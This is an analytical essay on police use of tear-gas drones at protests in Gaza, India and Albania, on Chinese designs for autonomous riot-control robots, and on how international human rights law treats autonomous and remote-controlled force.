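Protesters cannot win over a fully autonomous drone by befriending it, unless its designers built it to respond to them. They can still befriend the officers who follow the machines to make arrests, but gas may have cleared the square before those officers arrive.

Protesters could try to persuade the operator of a remote-controlled drone, who can see the crowd through a camera. They could hold up signs addressed to him, or campaigners could approach his family or hand out leaflets at the gates of his base. That is slower than talking to a man across a barricade, and the crowd would have trouble knowing whether it had worked. Thousands of people can see an officer lower his shield, but a drone hovering overhead looks the same whether its operator has decided not to fire or is waiting for the order.

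## Drones already used against crowds

Protesters have faced tear-gas drones since at least 2018, and companies were marketing them several years earlier. In 2014, the South African firm Desert Wolf said that a mining company had ordered 25 of its Skunk drones, each with four barrels for firing pepper balls. *Tear Gassing by Remote Control*, a 2015 report by the British researcher Michael Crowley, surveyed manufacturers' products. According to The Intercept, these included drones that could drop pepper spray on people's heads, ground robots that could fire large quantities of irritant at a crowd, and a system that could flood a prison with gas at the flick of a switch. One German product released tear gas automatically in response to a suspected robbery.

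Crowley warned that police could use such devices to gas large peaceful gatherings, and that they could help autonomous weapons spread. The drones police have flown over crowds since then are simpler than those he warned about. They drop a few grenades at a time, and nobody has shown that any of them chose its own targets.

### Gaza, Hebron and Shambhu

Israeli forces began dropping tear gas from drones on Palestinians near the Gaza fence in March 2018. Yaakov Shabtai, then commander of Israel's Border Police, told Israeli television that the drones removed the danger to his forces and let them reach places they previously could not. But snipers stayed at the fence and kept shooting. A United Nations commission of inquiry later counted 189 Palestinians killed at the demonstrations between 30 March and the end of 2018, 183 of them by live ammunition.

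The remote-controlled launcher that the Israeli army put above a checkpoint in Hebron in 2022 also lets soldiers fire from cover. The army called it a trial and said it would not fire live rounds. The launcher covers only the streets within range of the checkpoint, but protesters would find it harder to bring down than a drone.

India's first known case came in February 2024, when farmers from Punjab set out for Delhi to demand guaranteed crop prices. Haryana police blocked the road at Shambhu, on the border between the two states, and dropped tear gas from drones. Farmers flew kites to tangle the rotors.

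Gas dropped from drones helped the police stop the march, but it did not drive the farmers away. They camped on the highway for thirteen months, until Punjab's police sent in officers and earth-moving machines to clear them in March 2025.

### The Chandigarh drone

On 15 August 2026, India's Independence Day, a Sikh protest movement called the Qaumi Insaaf Morcha marched on Chandigarh, heading for the governor's residence. Police had put up three layers of barricades. Some protesters used tractors to pull the barricades away, and at about 2 p.m. a few arrived carrying swords. The police then sent up a drone, which officers described to Hindustan Times. Kanwardeep Kaur, a senior police officer in the city, said her force got the idea of using a drone from Haryana.

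The drone can lift 7 to 8 kg. A tear gas grenade weighs about 200 grams, so by weight alone the drone could carry at least 35, but the officers described a clamp that holds only one. Someone on the ground pulls the pin before loading, and the clamp then keeps the grenade from going off, as a thrower's hand normally would. The grenade bursts about four seconds after the clamp opens. The operator stands well away from the crowd, with a clear view of the site.

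The police did not give a height. Ignoring air resistance, a shell dropped from 30 metres would hit the ground after about 2.5 seconds at nearly 90 km/h and burst a second and a half later. The metal shell would hit anyone underneath before it released any gas. To burst in the air, it would have to be dropped from almost 80 metres, where aiming is harder.

Pushpendra Kumar, the city's inspector general of police, said the drone places shells more accurately, keeps officers safer and avoids wind blowing gas back at the person who threw it. He said the operator can also turn it round if civilians might be harmed. He promised to use it only in exceptional cases where police were at risk of injury.

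The point about wind is convincing for officers, who no longer have to stand upwind of the grenades they use. It is less reassuring for people living nearby, because the cloud still drifts after the shell lands. The claim about accuracy may also be right, but Kumar gave no figures, and his force had just used the drone for the first time.

The police used 100 tear gas shells that day and threw most of them by hand, perhaps because a drone would have been much slower. If it carried one shell at a time and each round trip took five minutes, including loading, it would need more than eight hours to deliver 100 shells. Ten officers could throw that many in a few minutes. Stones injured at least eight officers, so the drone did not keep police out of throwing range.

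Two other drones were in the air. One was filming, and the other carried a loudspeaker, which police said they used to communicate and negotiate with the marchers. The loudspeaker drone may have been the more useful one, since it can reach the front of a march, and poor communication was one of Nassauer's conditions for violence.

### Tirana, 28 November 2026

Albania's protests began in late May 2026 over a luxury resort planned for the south coast, a project involving an investment company owned by Jared Kushner, Donald Trump's son-in-law. By the autumn, students had joined and the movement wanted Prime Minister Edi Rama to resign. On 28 November, Independence Day, thousands gathered peacefully in Tirana's Skanderbeg Square. Small masked groups later threw stones and petrol bombs, broke windows at the transport ministry and the central bank, and tried to force the doors of the interior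 ministry, according to the Bosnian broadcaster ATV (2026). Police responded with water cannon, rubber bullets and tear gas, some of it from the air.

The Albanian newspaper Panorama published video of a drone dropping gas over the square, according to the Ukrainian outlet Новини.LIVE's *В столице Албании вспыхнули столкновения между протестующими и полицией*, which cites Reuters. Eni Ferhati, a journalist at the scene, said the drones would drop six canisters, fly back to the roof terraces of the ministries to pick up six more, and return. At 5 p.m., smoke covered the city centre and protesters were still in the square beside the mosque and the town hall, according to 24 Ore's *Tymi mbulon sheshin “Skënderbej”, policia hedh gaz lotsjellës nga dronët*.

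These reports do not establish who was flying the drones. Their regular trips between roof and square are not evidence that the drones used force autonomously, since an ordinary commercial drone can follow a programmed route while a person decides when to release its load.

Protesters brought down at least one drone and smashed it. A photograph of a downed drone shows the words "SPECRYS – Crystal Grating Technology" and a serial number. Koha Jonë's *Droni izraelit i rrëzuar sot po ngre shumë pikëpyetje!* (2026) connects the name to an Israeli company. *Lethal in Disguise 2*, a study of crowd-control weapons, lists that company as the maker of a system for releasing tear-gas capsules from drones. The newspaper cautioned that a label does not prove who built the drone, and that there was no public evidence of the Israeli government helping to suppress the protest. It also asked whether the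 drone belonged to the state police and what rules governed its use.

### What Albanian officials have confirmed

The next day, police issued a notice listing 12 arrests and 17 injured officers. Mesazhi's *Përplasjet gjatë protestës së djeshme kundër qeverisë, Policia* printed the notice and added that police had used drones to drop tear gas. The notice did not mention the drones, and neither did police chief Skënder Hita's long statement after the weekend, which Koha Jonë's *218 policë të plagosur, drejtori Hita* prints in full. Hita said that police must use their equipment lawfully and in proportion, and that several bodies were investigating complaints of excessive force.

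In early December, Ervin Demo, the interior minister, came closer to confirming that the police had used the drones. Європейська правда's *В Албанії опозиція закликає розслідувати розпилення сльозогінного газу поліцією на протестах* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Balkan Insight, presents him as defending the tear-gas drones. It quotes him as saying that the police use all permitted means of managing a crowd and that the authorities should check the complaint against them. Koha Jonë's *Kush qëndron pas protestave?* gives another version of his remarks, in which the police use "every means" against violent protests. Neither quotation contains the word "drone". His answer would make little sense if the police had not used drones, but it doesn't describe what they did.

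In November, Erald Kapri, an opposition member, had already asked Hita in parliament who supplied the four water-cannon trucks and the drones that had released tear gas at a student protest. Hita replied that partner police forces had provided the equipment used at protests, including the drones, at no cost to the state. He did not dispute that the drones had released gas, though he may just have been avoiding the subject. The exchange took place before 28 November, so police may have dropped gas on protesters earlier than most reports suggest.

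Hita did not name the partners, and reports differ on the terms. According to Albeu's *New equipment for dispersing protesters*, he said they had donated the equipment. Tv Klan's *Protestat, Hita nxjerr fotot e policëve të dëmtuar* quotes him as saying they had made it available but had not donated it. The difference matters because a foreign police force that lent its drones could ask for them back if it disliked how Albania was using them.

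Drones dropped tear gas over Skanderbeg Square, and the interior minister supported the police. Albanian officials have not said how many drones flew, who operated them, how much gas they dropped or who gave the order.

### Injuries and a crash

Counts of the injured in Tirana varied by outlet and over time. ATV first reported eight people in hospital, then 30 injured, nine of them police. Sky News Arabia's *فيديو لـ"مسيّرات الغاز".. أسلوب جديد لمواجهة المحتجين* gave the health ministry's figure that evening as 35, only one of them a police officer. The ministry's later total was 47. Its figures for two hospitals, in Albeu's *Ministry of Health gives update*, add up to 20 police officers, 15 protesters, six journalists, four passers-by, a security worker and a member of parliament. UNN reported 61, citing local media, and a Koha Jonë headline two days later gave 73, which probably included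 people hurt on 29 November.

None of these counts measures how many people the drones hurt. According to Kosmo (2026), the Albanian journalists' association said that rubber bullets, water cannon or gas canisters had hit several reporters, but the canisters could have come from launchers or drones. Until hospitals record which device caused an injury, nobody can tell whether gas dropped from drones injures more or fewer people than gas fired from launchers.

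A drone had also crashed in Tirana on 31 October, during a student protest outside the prime minister's office, but accounts conflict. Mesazhi's *Policia përdor dron për të hedhur gaz lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve* reports that a drone suspected of carrying tear gas lost control and fell. Radio Nacional reports that protesters brought down a drone that police were using to monitor them. A third account, *Protestuesit rrëzojnë dronin e policisë, vendosin tela gomëshpues për t’i ngadalësuar autobotet*, also reports that protesters brought down a drone that was filming, but describes it only as suspected of belonging to the police.

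Mesazhi and Radio Nacional agree that police then moved in with tear gas and water. If the drone simply failed, a technical fault may have led human officers to charge, since they could easily have mistaken the crash for an attack. Protesters can also misread what a police drone is doing.

### The police who stayed on the ground

In all these places, the machines worked alongside a large human force. 24 Ore's *Protestat e 28 dhe 29 Nëntorit, u ndaluan 60 persona* reports that police in Tirana detained 60 people over the weekend of 28 and 29 November and formally arrested 24 of them. Each detainee had to be caught and held by a person. Hita reported that 218 officers had been injured since 13 October.

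The drones may still have prevented some injuries despite that figure. Without them, more officers might have had to advance across the square, and more might have been hurt. Testing this would require comparing similar protests with and without drones, but police tend to send drones to the worst ones. The figures do show that drones have not yet taken police out of danger. Shabtai and Kumar both offered safety as a reason for using them, but officers at Chandigarh and Tirana still went to hospital or were injured by stones.

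Police officers in Tirana were also easier to hold to account than drone operators. When a rubber bullet hit Kliti Hoti, an opposition member of parliament, on 29 November, the police immediately suspended the officer who had fired it. No report mentions any action against a drone operator. Hoti's position probably explains some of the speed, but a rubber bullet is also easier to trace because it comes from a gun in an officer's hands. Someone choking under a drone cannot tell which roof it came from or who was controlling it.

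### How crowds respond

Crowds have tried to break the drones, as the kites at Shambhu and the wreck in Tirana show. Protesters have long attacked police equipment, and at the October protest in Tirana people also laid spiked wire on the boulevard to puncture the tyres of water-cannon trucks. Some people who would never throw a stone at an officer may be willing to throw one at a drone because it cannot be hurt, but a government can still present the footage as proof of a violent mob.

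There is little sign that the gas drones scared people off for long. The crowd in Tirana stayed in the square after repeated drops and clashed with police again on Sunday, and on Monday protesters blocked the road outside police headquarters before marching back to the square, as Koha Jonë's *Lironi çunat* describes. Attendance had fallen since late October, when a new law set fines of up to 500,000 lek (about $6,100) for violence, looting or hiding one's face at protests, according to Sky News Arabia. Fear of drones may have contributed, but the fines are a simpler explanation.

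The evidence of backfire is no stronger. Koha Jonë's *Bardhi akuzon Ramën* reports that Gazment Bardhi, who leads the opposition Democratic Party's members of parliament, accused Rama's regime of openly bombing its own citizens with poison. An opposition leader would say something similar about any crackdown. The European Union called for an investigation into excessive police force in general. People also had the rubber bullets and the injured journalists to be angry about that weekend, so nobody can tell how much of the anger the drones caused.

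### The operator's choice

In each of these cases, drones extended the reach of police or soldiers who were already willing to use force. The Chandigarh police threw most of the gas themselves. At Gaza, soldiers fired live rounds at the same protests where drones dropped gas, and in Tirana, police shot rubber bullets beneath the drones. These cases therefore don't show what a government gains by using machines in place of people who can refuse orders. Showing that would require a case where police would not use force and machines were used instead.

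These drones also left a decision to the operator. Kumar mentioned the option of turning the drone back as a protection for civilians, and it is a real one. An operator who does not want to gas a crowd can also turn the drone back and say afterwards that he saw a child, although the drone's camera may have recorded whether there was one.

No report from any of these protests describes an operator doing this. In Tirana, the drones flew back to the ministry roofs after every six canisters anyway, so only whoever was reloading them there would have noticed.

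## Designs for riot control without officers on the scene

In April 2026, the South China Morning Post reported on a Chinese study of a riot squad with no people in it. Drones, driverless armoured vehicles and robot dogs would do everything, including making arrests, whereas the drones over Tirana and Chandigarh only delivered tear gas and police officers did the rest. Du Bo led the research at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force for internal security, and it appeared in the journal *Command Control & Simulation*.

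It is a study, and nobody has reported that the armed police have built such a squad or sent one against a crowd.

Du's scenario begins with a false rumour of a military coup. A crowd gathers in the central square of a big city and sets out to attack government buildings, according to Il Giornale, an Italian newspaper. Du and his colleagues call the government side the Red Force and blame "external powers" for inciting violence to delay unification. According to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, they call Taipei "New City", so the setting appears to be Taiwan after a Chinese takeover.

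The machines then act in four stages:

- **Reconnaissance:** drones and other scouts scan the crowd and pick out the people who seem to be inciting it.
- **Blockade:** ground vehicles close the roads and hem in the crowd with movable barriers.
- **Cognitive warfare:** other units broadcast messages to the crowd and jam its communications, so that nobody can spread the protest online.
- **Arrest:** drones, armoured vehicles and robot dogs seize the people identified earlier, mainly with nets and electric-shock weapons.

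An AI command system coordinates all four stages, and the rest of the crowd goes home by itself.

The plan depends heavily on that last assumption. Du's protesters believe a false rumour, so removing the people who spread it might well end the protest. People protesting over a stolen election would still have a reason to protest after the arrests. Arrests also work better before a crowd forms. In the earlier example of 100 people whose thresholds averaged 25, nearly everyone ended up protesting. If police had first arrested the five people most ready to protest, nobody would have started. Arresting the same five after the crowd had formed would leave about 95 people, far more than almost any of them needed to join.

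Cutting communications can also backfire by spreading protests beyond what barriers around one square could contain. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour (2014) argued that when Egypt shut down the internet and mobile phones in January 2011, protests spread from Tahrir Square to many parts of Cairo, partly because people had to go outside to find out what was happening.

### What the supervisors would do

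Il Giornale and Libero's *Il futuro della polizia, cani robot e droni per gestire le folle* both report that human supervisors would stay away from the scene and set ethical limits for the machines instead of giving tactical orders. But TechRadar's *Robots are fighting wars and helping to quash riots* reports that humans would still decide on arrests remotely. The two matching accounts do little to settle the question, because the outlets were summarising someone else's study and could easily have copied the same mistake.

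The difference greatly affects how many chances a person has to disobey. In the Italian version, the squad is fully autonomous, so a supervisor might forbid electric shocks against children in the morning and have no say in whom the machines seize that afternoon. In TechRadar's version, somebody has to approve each arrest and can refuse or stall each time. Setting limits for a fleet also closely resembles setting the dial in the cheating experiments, the setup in which people were least honest.

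Du had worked on a related idea before. *Unmanned combat concept based on DoDAF research on systematic description method* (Li, Du and Liu, 2025) describes an unmanned "capture and control operation" using DoDAF, a standard US Department of Defense framework for setting out the parts of a system and how they relate. The paper suggests that the 2026 study was part of a longer effort, but describing such a system is far from building a machine that can catch someone.

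The armed police also have more basic problems. Zhao and Yuan (2025), of the force's command college, write in *Research on construction of emergency response platform for handling sudden incidents* that the force predicts situations too late, processes intelligence slowly and has poor command links. Du's squad would need to predict situations, process intelligence and relay commands reliably within seconds.

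Even the force's engineers may not want to remove people altogether. The South China Morning Post read the study as a sign of growing interest in operations run almost entirely by machines, after years in which the armed police had favoured teams of people and machines. But at a Beijing counterterrorism forum in October 2026, Wu Husheng, a representative of Du's university, named collaboration between people and machines as a priority, according to *Intelligent unmanned counterterrorism equipment showcased at intl forum* (Fan and Sun, 2026). Wu was talking about special forces fighting terrorists, so he may think differently about protests.

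China's leaders also have a political reason for caution. Wuthnow (2022), in *Who Commands the Gun?*, explains that recent reforms reduced local officials' control over the armed police and gave more authority to Xi Jinping. Leaders who have just taken decisions away from provincial officials may not want to hand them to software. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Cheung (2025) similarly predicted that the regular military's centralised command could slow its move to full autonomy.

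Interest in such systems extends beyond China. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *DDDAMS-based Urban Surveillance and Crowd Control via UAVs and UGVs* describes an American framework for watching and controlling crowds with drones and ground vehicles. One of its performance measures is the percentage of the crowd that the vehicles cover, which is much easier to calculate than people's intentions.

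### Machines on show

Fuxi, a humanoid robot with a shield and baton, looks more like a riot officer than any other machine displayed in 2026. Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, showed it at a Beijing robotics conference in August. According to the Ukrainian site Minfin, which cites Japan's Kyodo News, Fuxi can push people back with its shield, and its developers trained its movements on data from armed police officers. Such data can teach a robot to swing a baton, but it can't teach the robot to decide when to do so.

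Norinco describes Fuxi as a remote-controlled machine. It weighs around 90 kg and copies a human operator's movements in real time, the company told Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. On sentry duty, it can identify people and raise an alarm by itself. Minfin reports that Fuxi is still in testing and that nothing shown in public indicates that it decides on its own to use force. OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026) calls the robots at the conference "AI-powered", which readers could easily mistake for autonomous.

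Fuxi would leave its operator more room to shirk than the robotic guns in Hebron do. Those guns correct the soldier's aim, whereas Fuxi copies its operator's movements, so he should be able to soften a baton blow by swinging gently.

A robot dog from the Chinese company Nexwise resembles Du's arrest units more closely. If someone raises a knife in front of it, it fires a net. Tay (2026) reports in *How to catch a baddie* that the company trained it to respond on its own to more than 200 scenarios, including suspicious or hostile behaviour. Nexwise has sold its devices to 30 Chinese cities and exports to more than 20 countries. Tay saw the dog at a police technology fair during a programme organised by a Chinese public diplomacy association, and he cites no independent test of it.

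The figure of 200 scenarios doesn't show how often the dog responds correctly, or how many of those responses use the net. In most of them it might only sound an alarm. A useful test would send a thousand people past the dog, some carrying knives and others carrying umbrellas, phones or bread, and count how many in each group it netted.

The RT-G, a large rolling ball made by the Shenzhen firm Logon Technology, patrols city streets alongside officers. Engineers originally designed it to explore places such as caves and burning buildings. eWeek's *China Tests Autonomous ‘Spherical’ Robot Police Unit in Cities* (2026) gives its top speed as 35 km/h and describes footage of it chasing suspects and knocking them down. The OECD's *China Deploys AI-Powered Spherical Crime-Fighting Robot* (2024) reports that it also carries nets and recognises faces, and classes it as a potential hazard but records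 no actual abuse. The suspects in the footage may be actors, and catching one in an open street is weak evidence that the robot could find and hold one in a crowd.

Ambitious claims about Chinese police robots date back to at least 2016, when military researchers unveiled AnBot and the headline of Chen's *Meet China's RoboCop* promised a robot officer that would not tire "or second-guess commands". AnBot could patrol by itself, but control-room staff fired its electric-shock device remotely, according to The Washington Times (2016), so a person could still question an order to fire it.

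| Machine | Tools | What it reportedly does by itself | Who decides on force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnBot | Clamp, electric-shock device | Patrols, recharges | Remote operator, for the shock device |
| RT-G | Nets | Navigates, recognises faces | Unclear |
| Nexwise robot dog | Net | Detects a threat and fires | The machine, by press accounts |
| Fuxi | Shield, baton | Identifies people, raises alarms | Remote operator |

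No independent test of any of these machines against a crowd appears to be public. Chinese authorities, citing national security, have classified most information about how many police robots they have and how well they work, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese robocop can boost police patrol resources 10 fold survey finds*. The article covers a study from the country's police university that credited a robot with more than ten times an officer's patrol workload. The ability to cover ground without getting bored is useful on patrol but little help in a riot.

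These designs should still be taken seriously. In *China's War Wolves*, Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026) argue that the Chinese military's robot dogs are not propaganda props and show how the country turns commercial technology into weapons. They work for an American think tank that takes a hard line on China, but police could also adapt commercial technology in this way.

### Fifty people in a crowd of twenty thousand

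Du's arrest stage requires machines to find the right people. Suppose that 50 people in a crowd of 20,000 are wanted, and that the system detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

The system finds 45 of the 50 wanted people. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 19,950, or about 200, so the machines seize about 245 people, fewer than one in five of whom are wanted. Even a 1 per cent error rate has this result because there are 399 other people for every wanted one. To seize more wanted people than unwanted ones, the system would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one in 440 of the others.

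Facial recognition can match faces to a list fairly accurately in good conditions. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the London police's live system in 2023, it found that at one setting the system detected 89 per cent of the people on a list and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. At that rate, a robot that seized everyone the system flagged would wrongly seize three or four people in a crowd of 20,000. However, the test involved people walking past a camera, and did not measure accuracy on people wearing masks in tear gas.

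Du's system has a harder task because it must identify who is inciting the crowd. From above, a woman directing an attack can look the same as one calling her son, and a man charging the police line can look the same as one running from gas behind him. Experienced officers would disagree about some of these cases, so engineers have no reliable set of right answers to train a system on. According to Il Giornale, the designers still have to solve the problem of telling a violent instigator from a panicking passer-by.

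Checking each person a second time would tend to repeat the first check's mistakes, because a man who looks like his wanted brother in one picture will look like him in the next. If the mistakes were independent, checking twice would wrongly flag only 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or about two people, while still finding about 40 of the 50.

Human reviewers could catch some of those mistakes. Five people spending ten seconds on each flag could check all 245 in about eight minutes. This would protect many innocent protesters, but it would also put people who can disobey back into the process. A reviewer who sympathised with the protest could reject a few correct matches, and his superiors would struggle to tell this from ordinary caution.

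In this example, someone who stands quietly at the edge runs the same 1 per cent risk of being wrongly seized as someone who chants all afternoon. A government might not mind these errors if they frighten people, but they give an ordinary protester a reason to stay at home, not a reason to behave more cautiously once she is there. They also give the families of 200 people who had done nothing reason to be furious.

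### Getting through the crowd

Walking through a crowd is a very different problem for a robot from running along a road. On 19 April 2026, a humanoid robot won a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, beating the men's world record, according to Asia Society's *China's humanoid robot beats men’s world marathon record*. At four people per square metre, a crowd of 20,000 fills a square about 70 metres across. To reach someone in the middle, a robot dog would have to cover about 35 metres with no gaps to walk through.

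Protesters can block a ground robot by standing still if it is designed to stop whenever someone is in its way. If it is allowed to push through, it may knock people down where others will step on them. Drones avoid this problem, but a net dropped from above can also catch people standing next to the target. The net only holds the target in place, so something still has to get him past other protesters, who may try to cut him free.

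The barriers could also cause a crush if even one exit is blocked. If vehicles have closed the roads and the messages overhead tell people to leave, the machines must keep exits open and people must know where the exits are, but the same squad has just cut off their phones. Police commanders have often made the mistake of blocking exits, even without robots.

### Batteries, jamming and hacking

AnBot could run for about eight hours and recharge itself, according to Popular Science's *China Debuts Anbot, The Police Robot*. Shoving people with a shield would drain a robot's battery much faster than patrolling an airport. Small drones usually fly for only about half an hour. If each drone then needs an hour to return and recharge, it spends a third of its time over the crowd, so keeping 20 in the air takes 60. A government can buy that many, but protesters can also wait, as the farmers at Shambhu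 did.

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. Fuxi would be of little use if its link to the operator were jammed, since it copies his movements. A robot dog that makes its own decisions could keep working, though it might lose contact with the rest of the squad. Resistance to jamming therefore gives engineers a reason to remove the human operator even if nobody doubts his loyalty. The cognitive warfare units would also be jamming the crowd's phones a few metres from machines that need to communicate with one another, so the designers would have to prevent the jamming from disrupting the machines' own signals.

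Foreign governments have powerful jammers and skilled hackers that most protesters lack. An expert in Beijing warned that hackers could target the central AI system and its communications network, Kyunghyang Shinmun reports. The warning is especially relevant to Du's scenario, in which foreign powers are behind the unrest.

### The people still needed

The staffing figures below are guesses at how many people a government would need to clear the crowd of 20,000 in a single day with the fleet of 200 drones and ground robots described at the start, assuming the machines worked. They are meant to show which jobs need the most people.

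| Job | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Command and supervision | Two commanders, and one supervisor per 20 machines | 12 |
| Charging and repair | One technician per 10 machines | 20 |
| Transporting machines | One driver per 20 machines | 10 |
| Taking custody of prisoners | 245 people in four hours, with two officers spending 20 minutes on each | 42 |
| Transporting prisoners | A driver and two guards for each of seven buses | 21 |

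That makes 105 people, compared with the 300 officers in the first example. Sixty-three of the 105 handle prisoners, so the government could empty the square with 42 if it arrested nobody.

Better autonomy would not reduce the total by much. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese newspaper, mentions a Swedish exercise in which one soldier controlled a formation of a hundred drones. At that ratio, two supervisors could replace the ten in the table, cutting the total by only eight. Better identification would cut it far more, because most of the prison work in this example comes from the system's mistakes. If the machines seized only the 45 people the police wanted, eight officers and two buses would be enough, and the total would fall to 56.

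Even with a spare for every post, a ruler would have to vet only 210 people for a protest in one city, so he could choose the 2 per cent he trusts most from a force of 10,000. If protests took place in twenty cities on the same day, he would need 4,200 people, or 42 per cent of the force, and would have to use many whom he trusts less. A movement facing machines would therefore have good reason to protest in many cities at once.

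He would also depend on detectives, jailers and engineers who work away from the protests, and on suppliers who may be abroad. Cheung reported in 2025 that China's robot makers relied on foreign suppliers for advanced AI processors and high-end actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints. That dependence may be shrinking, since Norinco claims to have developed all of Fuxi's technology in China. But a smaller country that imported its riot robots would need its supplier to keep cooperating.

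Chinese police still seem to expect to catch people by hand. At the fair where Tay saw the robot dog, an officer was showing a forked pole he had invented after a man with a knife injured him. Its teeth tighten when the person caught in it struggles. Manufacturers have made nearly 50,000 of the poles.

In Du's plan, the officers who collect the prisoners would be the hardest for a ruler to do without. When they opened the nets, they would find that four out of five prisoners were people the police had never been looking for. An officer who wanted to let a prisoner go could write that the machine had caught the wrong person, which would usually be true.

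## Law and proposed safeguards

Du's riot squad would surround a whole crowd and seize people software had picked out. International human rights law already restricts both tactics. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects peaceful assembly. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the treaty, explained in General Comment 37 what this protection requires of police. Under the comment, police may encircle part of a crowd only to deal with actual or imminent violence from that part, and indiscriminate mass arrests are unlawful.

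China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The covenant binds governments that have ratified it, such as those of Albania, India and Iran, but the committee cannot force them to comply. The committee's comment is an influential interpretation of the covenant, but it is not law. Two other UN documents are also influential but not binding: the 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, and the guidance on less-lethal weapons from UN Human Rights, an office separate from the committee.

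### A drone over a blocked junction

Under the UN standards, force by a fully autonomous drone has to pass the same tests as force by an officer. For example, if a drone armed with pepper balls were hovering over 2,000 people blocking a road junction and a man near the front threw a bottle, those tests would apply to any force the drone used.

Any use of force needs a basis in law and a legitimate aim. General Comment 37 allows police to disperse a crowd only in exceptional cases, for example when the assembly as a whole is no longer peaceful. If a peaceful crowd is blocking traffic, the disruption normally has to be "serious and sustained", and an authorised official has to give the order. A human commander can settle most of this before launching the drone, so legality is probably the easiest test for a machine to pass. But if the crowd then opens a lane for cars, the drone has to detect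 the change and account for the fact that dispersal may no longer be lawful.

Police also have to take precautions. They should plan operations so that force is less likely to be necessary, try to calm people down, warn them before using force, and take special care with children, pregnant women and other vulnerable people. A machine can easily play a warning and wait, but it would have more trouble noticing that nobody heard the warning over the drums, or that the people at the back cannot leave because a bus is blocking the street.

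Necessity is harder for a drone to judge. The Basic Principles require officers to try non-violent means first, and General Comment 37 requires them to stop using force once the need has passed. The drone therefore has to predict what a man throwing bottles will do if it holds fire. His friends may already be pulling him away. Recordings of past protests are a poor guide, because once police have fired at someone, nobody can see what he would have done otherwise. An officer can shout at the man and see how he responds. A drone with a loudspeaker could do this too, but it would need to understand his answer.

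Even necessary force has to be proportionate to the threat. Engineers can estimate how likely a pepper ball is to injure an eye, but they can't measure how much risk to a person's sight is acceptable to stop someone from throwing another bottle. If they set a limit in advance, they would be making that decision for a crowd they have never seen.

Software can also treat groups differently. Suppose 2,000 people in a crowd of 20,000 belong to an ethnic minority, and the system wrongly identifies 3 per cent of them as violent, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else. It would wrongly target 60 people from the minority and 180 others, so the minority would be a tenth of the crowd but suffer a quarter of the mistakes. Engineers can measure and reduce this bias if they have good test data. UN Human Rights wants governments to have less-lethal weapons tested independently of the manufacturer and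 to publish national figures on the deaths and serious injuries these weapons cause.

Someone must be accountable when police use force. Officers should be identifiable and record why they used it. A drone's log might show only that its software gave a protester a threat score of 0.83, which does not explain why hitting him was justified. Criminal law usually requires prosecutors to prove intent, or at least recklessness. A commander who ordered a lawful operation and could not have foreseen the machine's mistake may have acted without either. The state would still owe the victim a remedy, but perhaps no individual would be punished.

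Better engineering could make warnings clearer and identification less biased. It is much less likely to settle whether force was necessary and proportionate, because people disagree about those questions even when they know all the facts.

### What the UN texts say about machines

UN Human Rights advises that governments should authorise remote-controlled, automatic or autonomous less-lethal weapons only if they can ensure that ordinary use would be lawful. It also wants "an appropriate measure of human control". It is wary of remote force in general, because distance makes it harder for police to assess a situation and resolve it without violence.

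Under General Comment 37, police must never use fully autonomous systems at an assembly if those systems can use lethal force on people without meaningful human intervention. Police may use remote-controlled weapons "only with great caution", and the state is fully responsible for those weapons.

The November 2019 draft of the ban covered "lethal or less-lethal force", according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019). UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019) reports that the experts knew such weapons were not yet available but wanted to prohibit them in advance. Governments, campaigners and academics then commented on the draft, and the final text mentions only lethal force.

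The clearest UN ban on autonomous riot machines therefore leaves out the weapons they would most likely carry. A lawyer could argue that the ban still covers tear-gas drones because a falling gas grenade can kill, but the change in wording weakens that argument. The general tests of necessity and proportionality still apply to these drones.

Christof Heyns, the South African law professor who led the drafting, told the committee that the text did not bar remote-controlled drones, which might be acceptable in a hostage crisis. He also reported strong opposition to dropping tear gas on protesters from helicopters. A drone that drops tear gas does much the same thing with a smaller load, so people who object to using helicopters this way have reason to object to drones too.

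### Why policing differs from war

Heyns argued in 2016 that there are even stronger reasons to worry about fully autonomous weapons in policing than in war. A soldier may lawfully attack enemy soldiers because of the side they belong to, even if they pose no threat at that moment. A police officer has a duty to protect the public, including the person he is about to hurt, so he has to judge what that particular person is doing. A machine that could recognise an enemy tank would still be far from able to make this judgement.

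Heyns had also raised the subject in 2014, while he was the UN's investigator of unlawful killings. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* urged the UN Human Rights Council to stay involved with the issue of autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch made a similar case that year in *Shaking the Foundations*, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would threaten the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. The organisation doubted that a machine could sense what someone intends and talk him down, as people often can. Its 2025 report adds threats to peaceful assembly, privacy and non-discrimination. Human Rights Watch expects police as well as armies to use the weapons, and notes that human rights law applies in both peacetime and war.

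The dignity objection is that a person should not suffer violence because a program classified him as a target, even if the classification was correct. Unlike the other objections, it does not depend on how often machines make mistakes. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, accepts that autonomous weapons could comply with the rules of combat. But it argues that humans should keep making decisions that involve complex and conflicting values, because leaving those decisions to machines would violate human dignity.

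An angry officer with a baton can also violate someone's dignity. If machines injured half as many people as officers do, many protesters might prefer them, and anyone making the argument from dignity would have to explain why those protesters were wrong. The argument is more convincing against machines that kill, because the victim cannot appeal afterwards, than against a drone that plays a warning and then releases a small amount of gas.

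### The case for regulated use

Supporters of armed police robots think that operators who are out of danger would use force more carefully than frightened officers. Police in Chula Vista, California, sent an unarmed drone after a caller reported a man waving a gun. Its operator saw that the "gun" was a cigarette lighter and told the officers who were on their way. This is good evidence for sending a camera ahead of the police, but it does not show that the drone should be armed.

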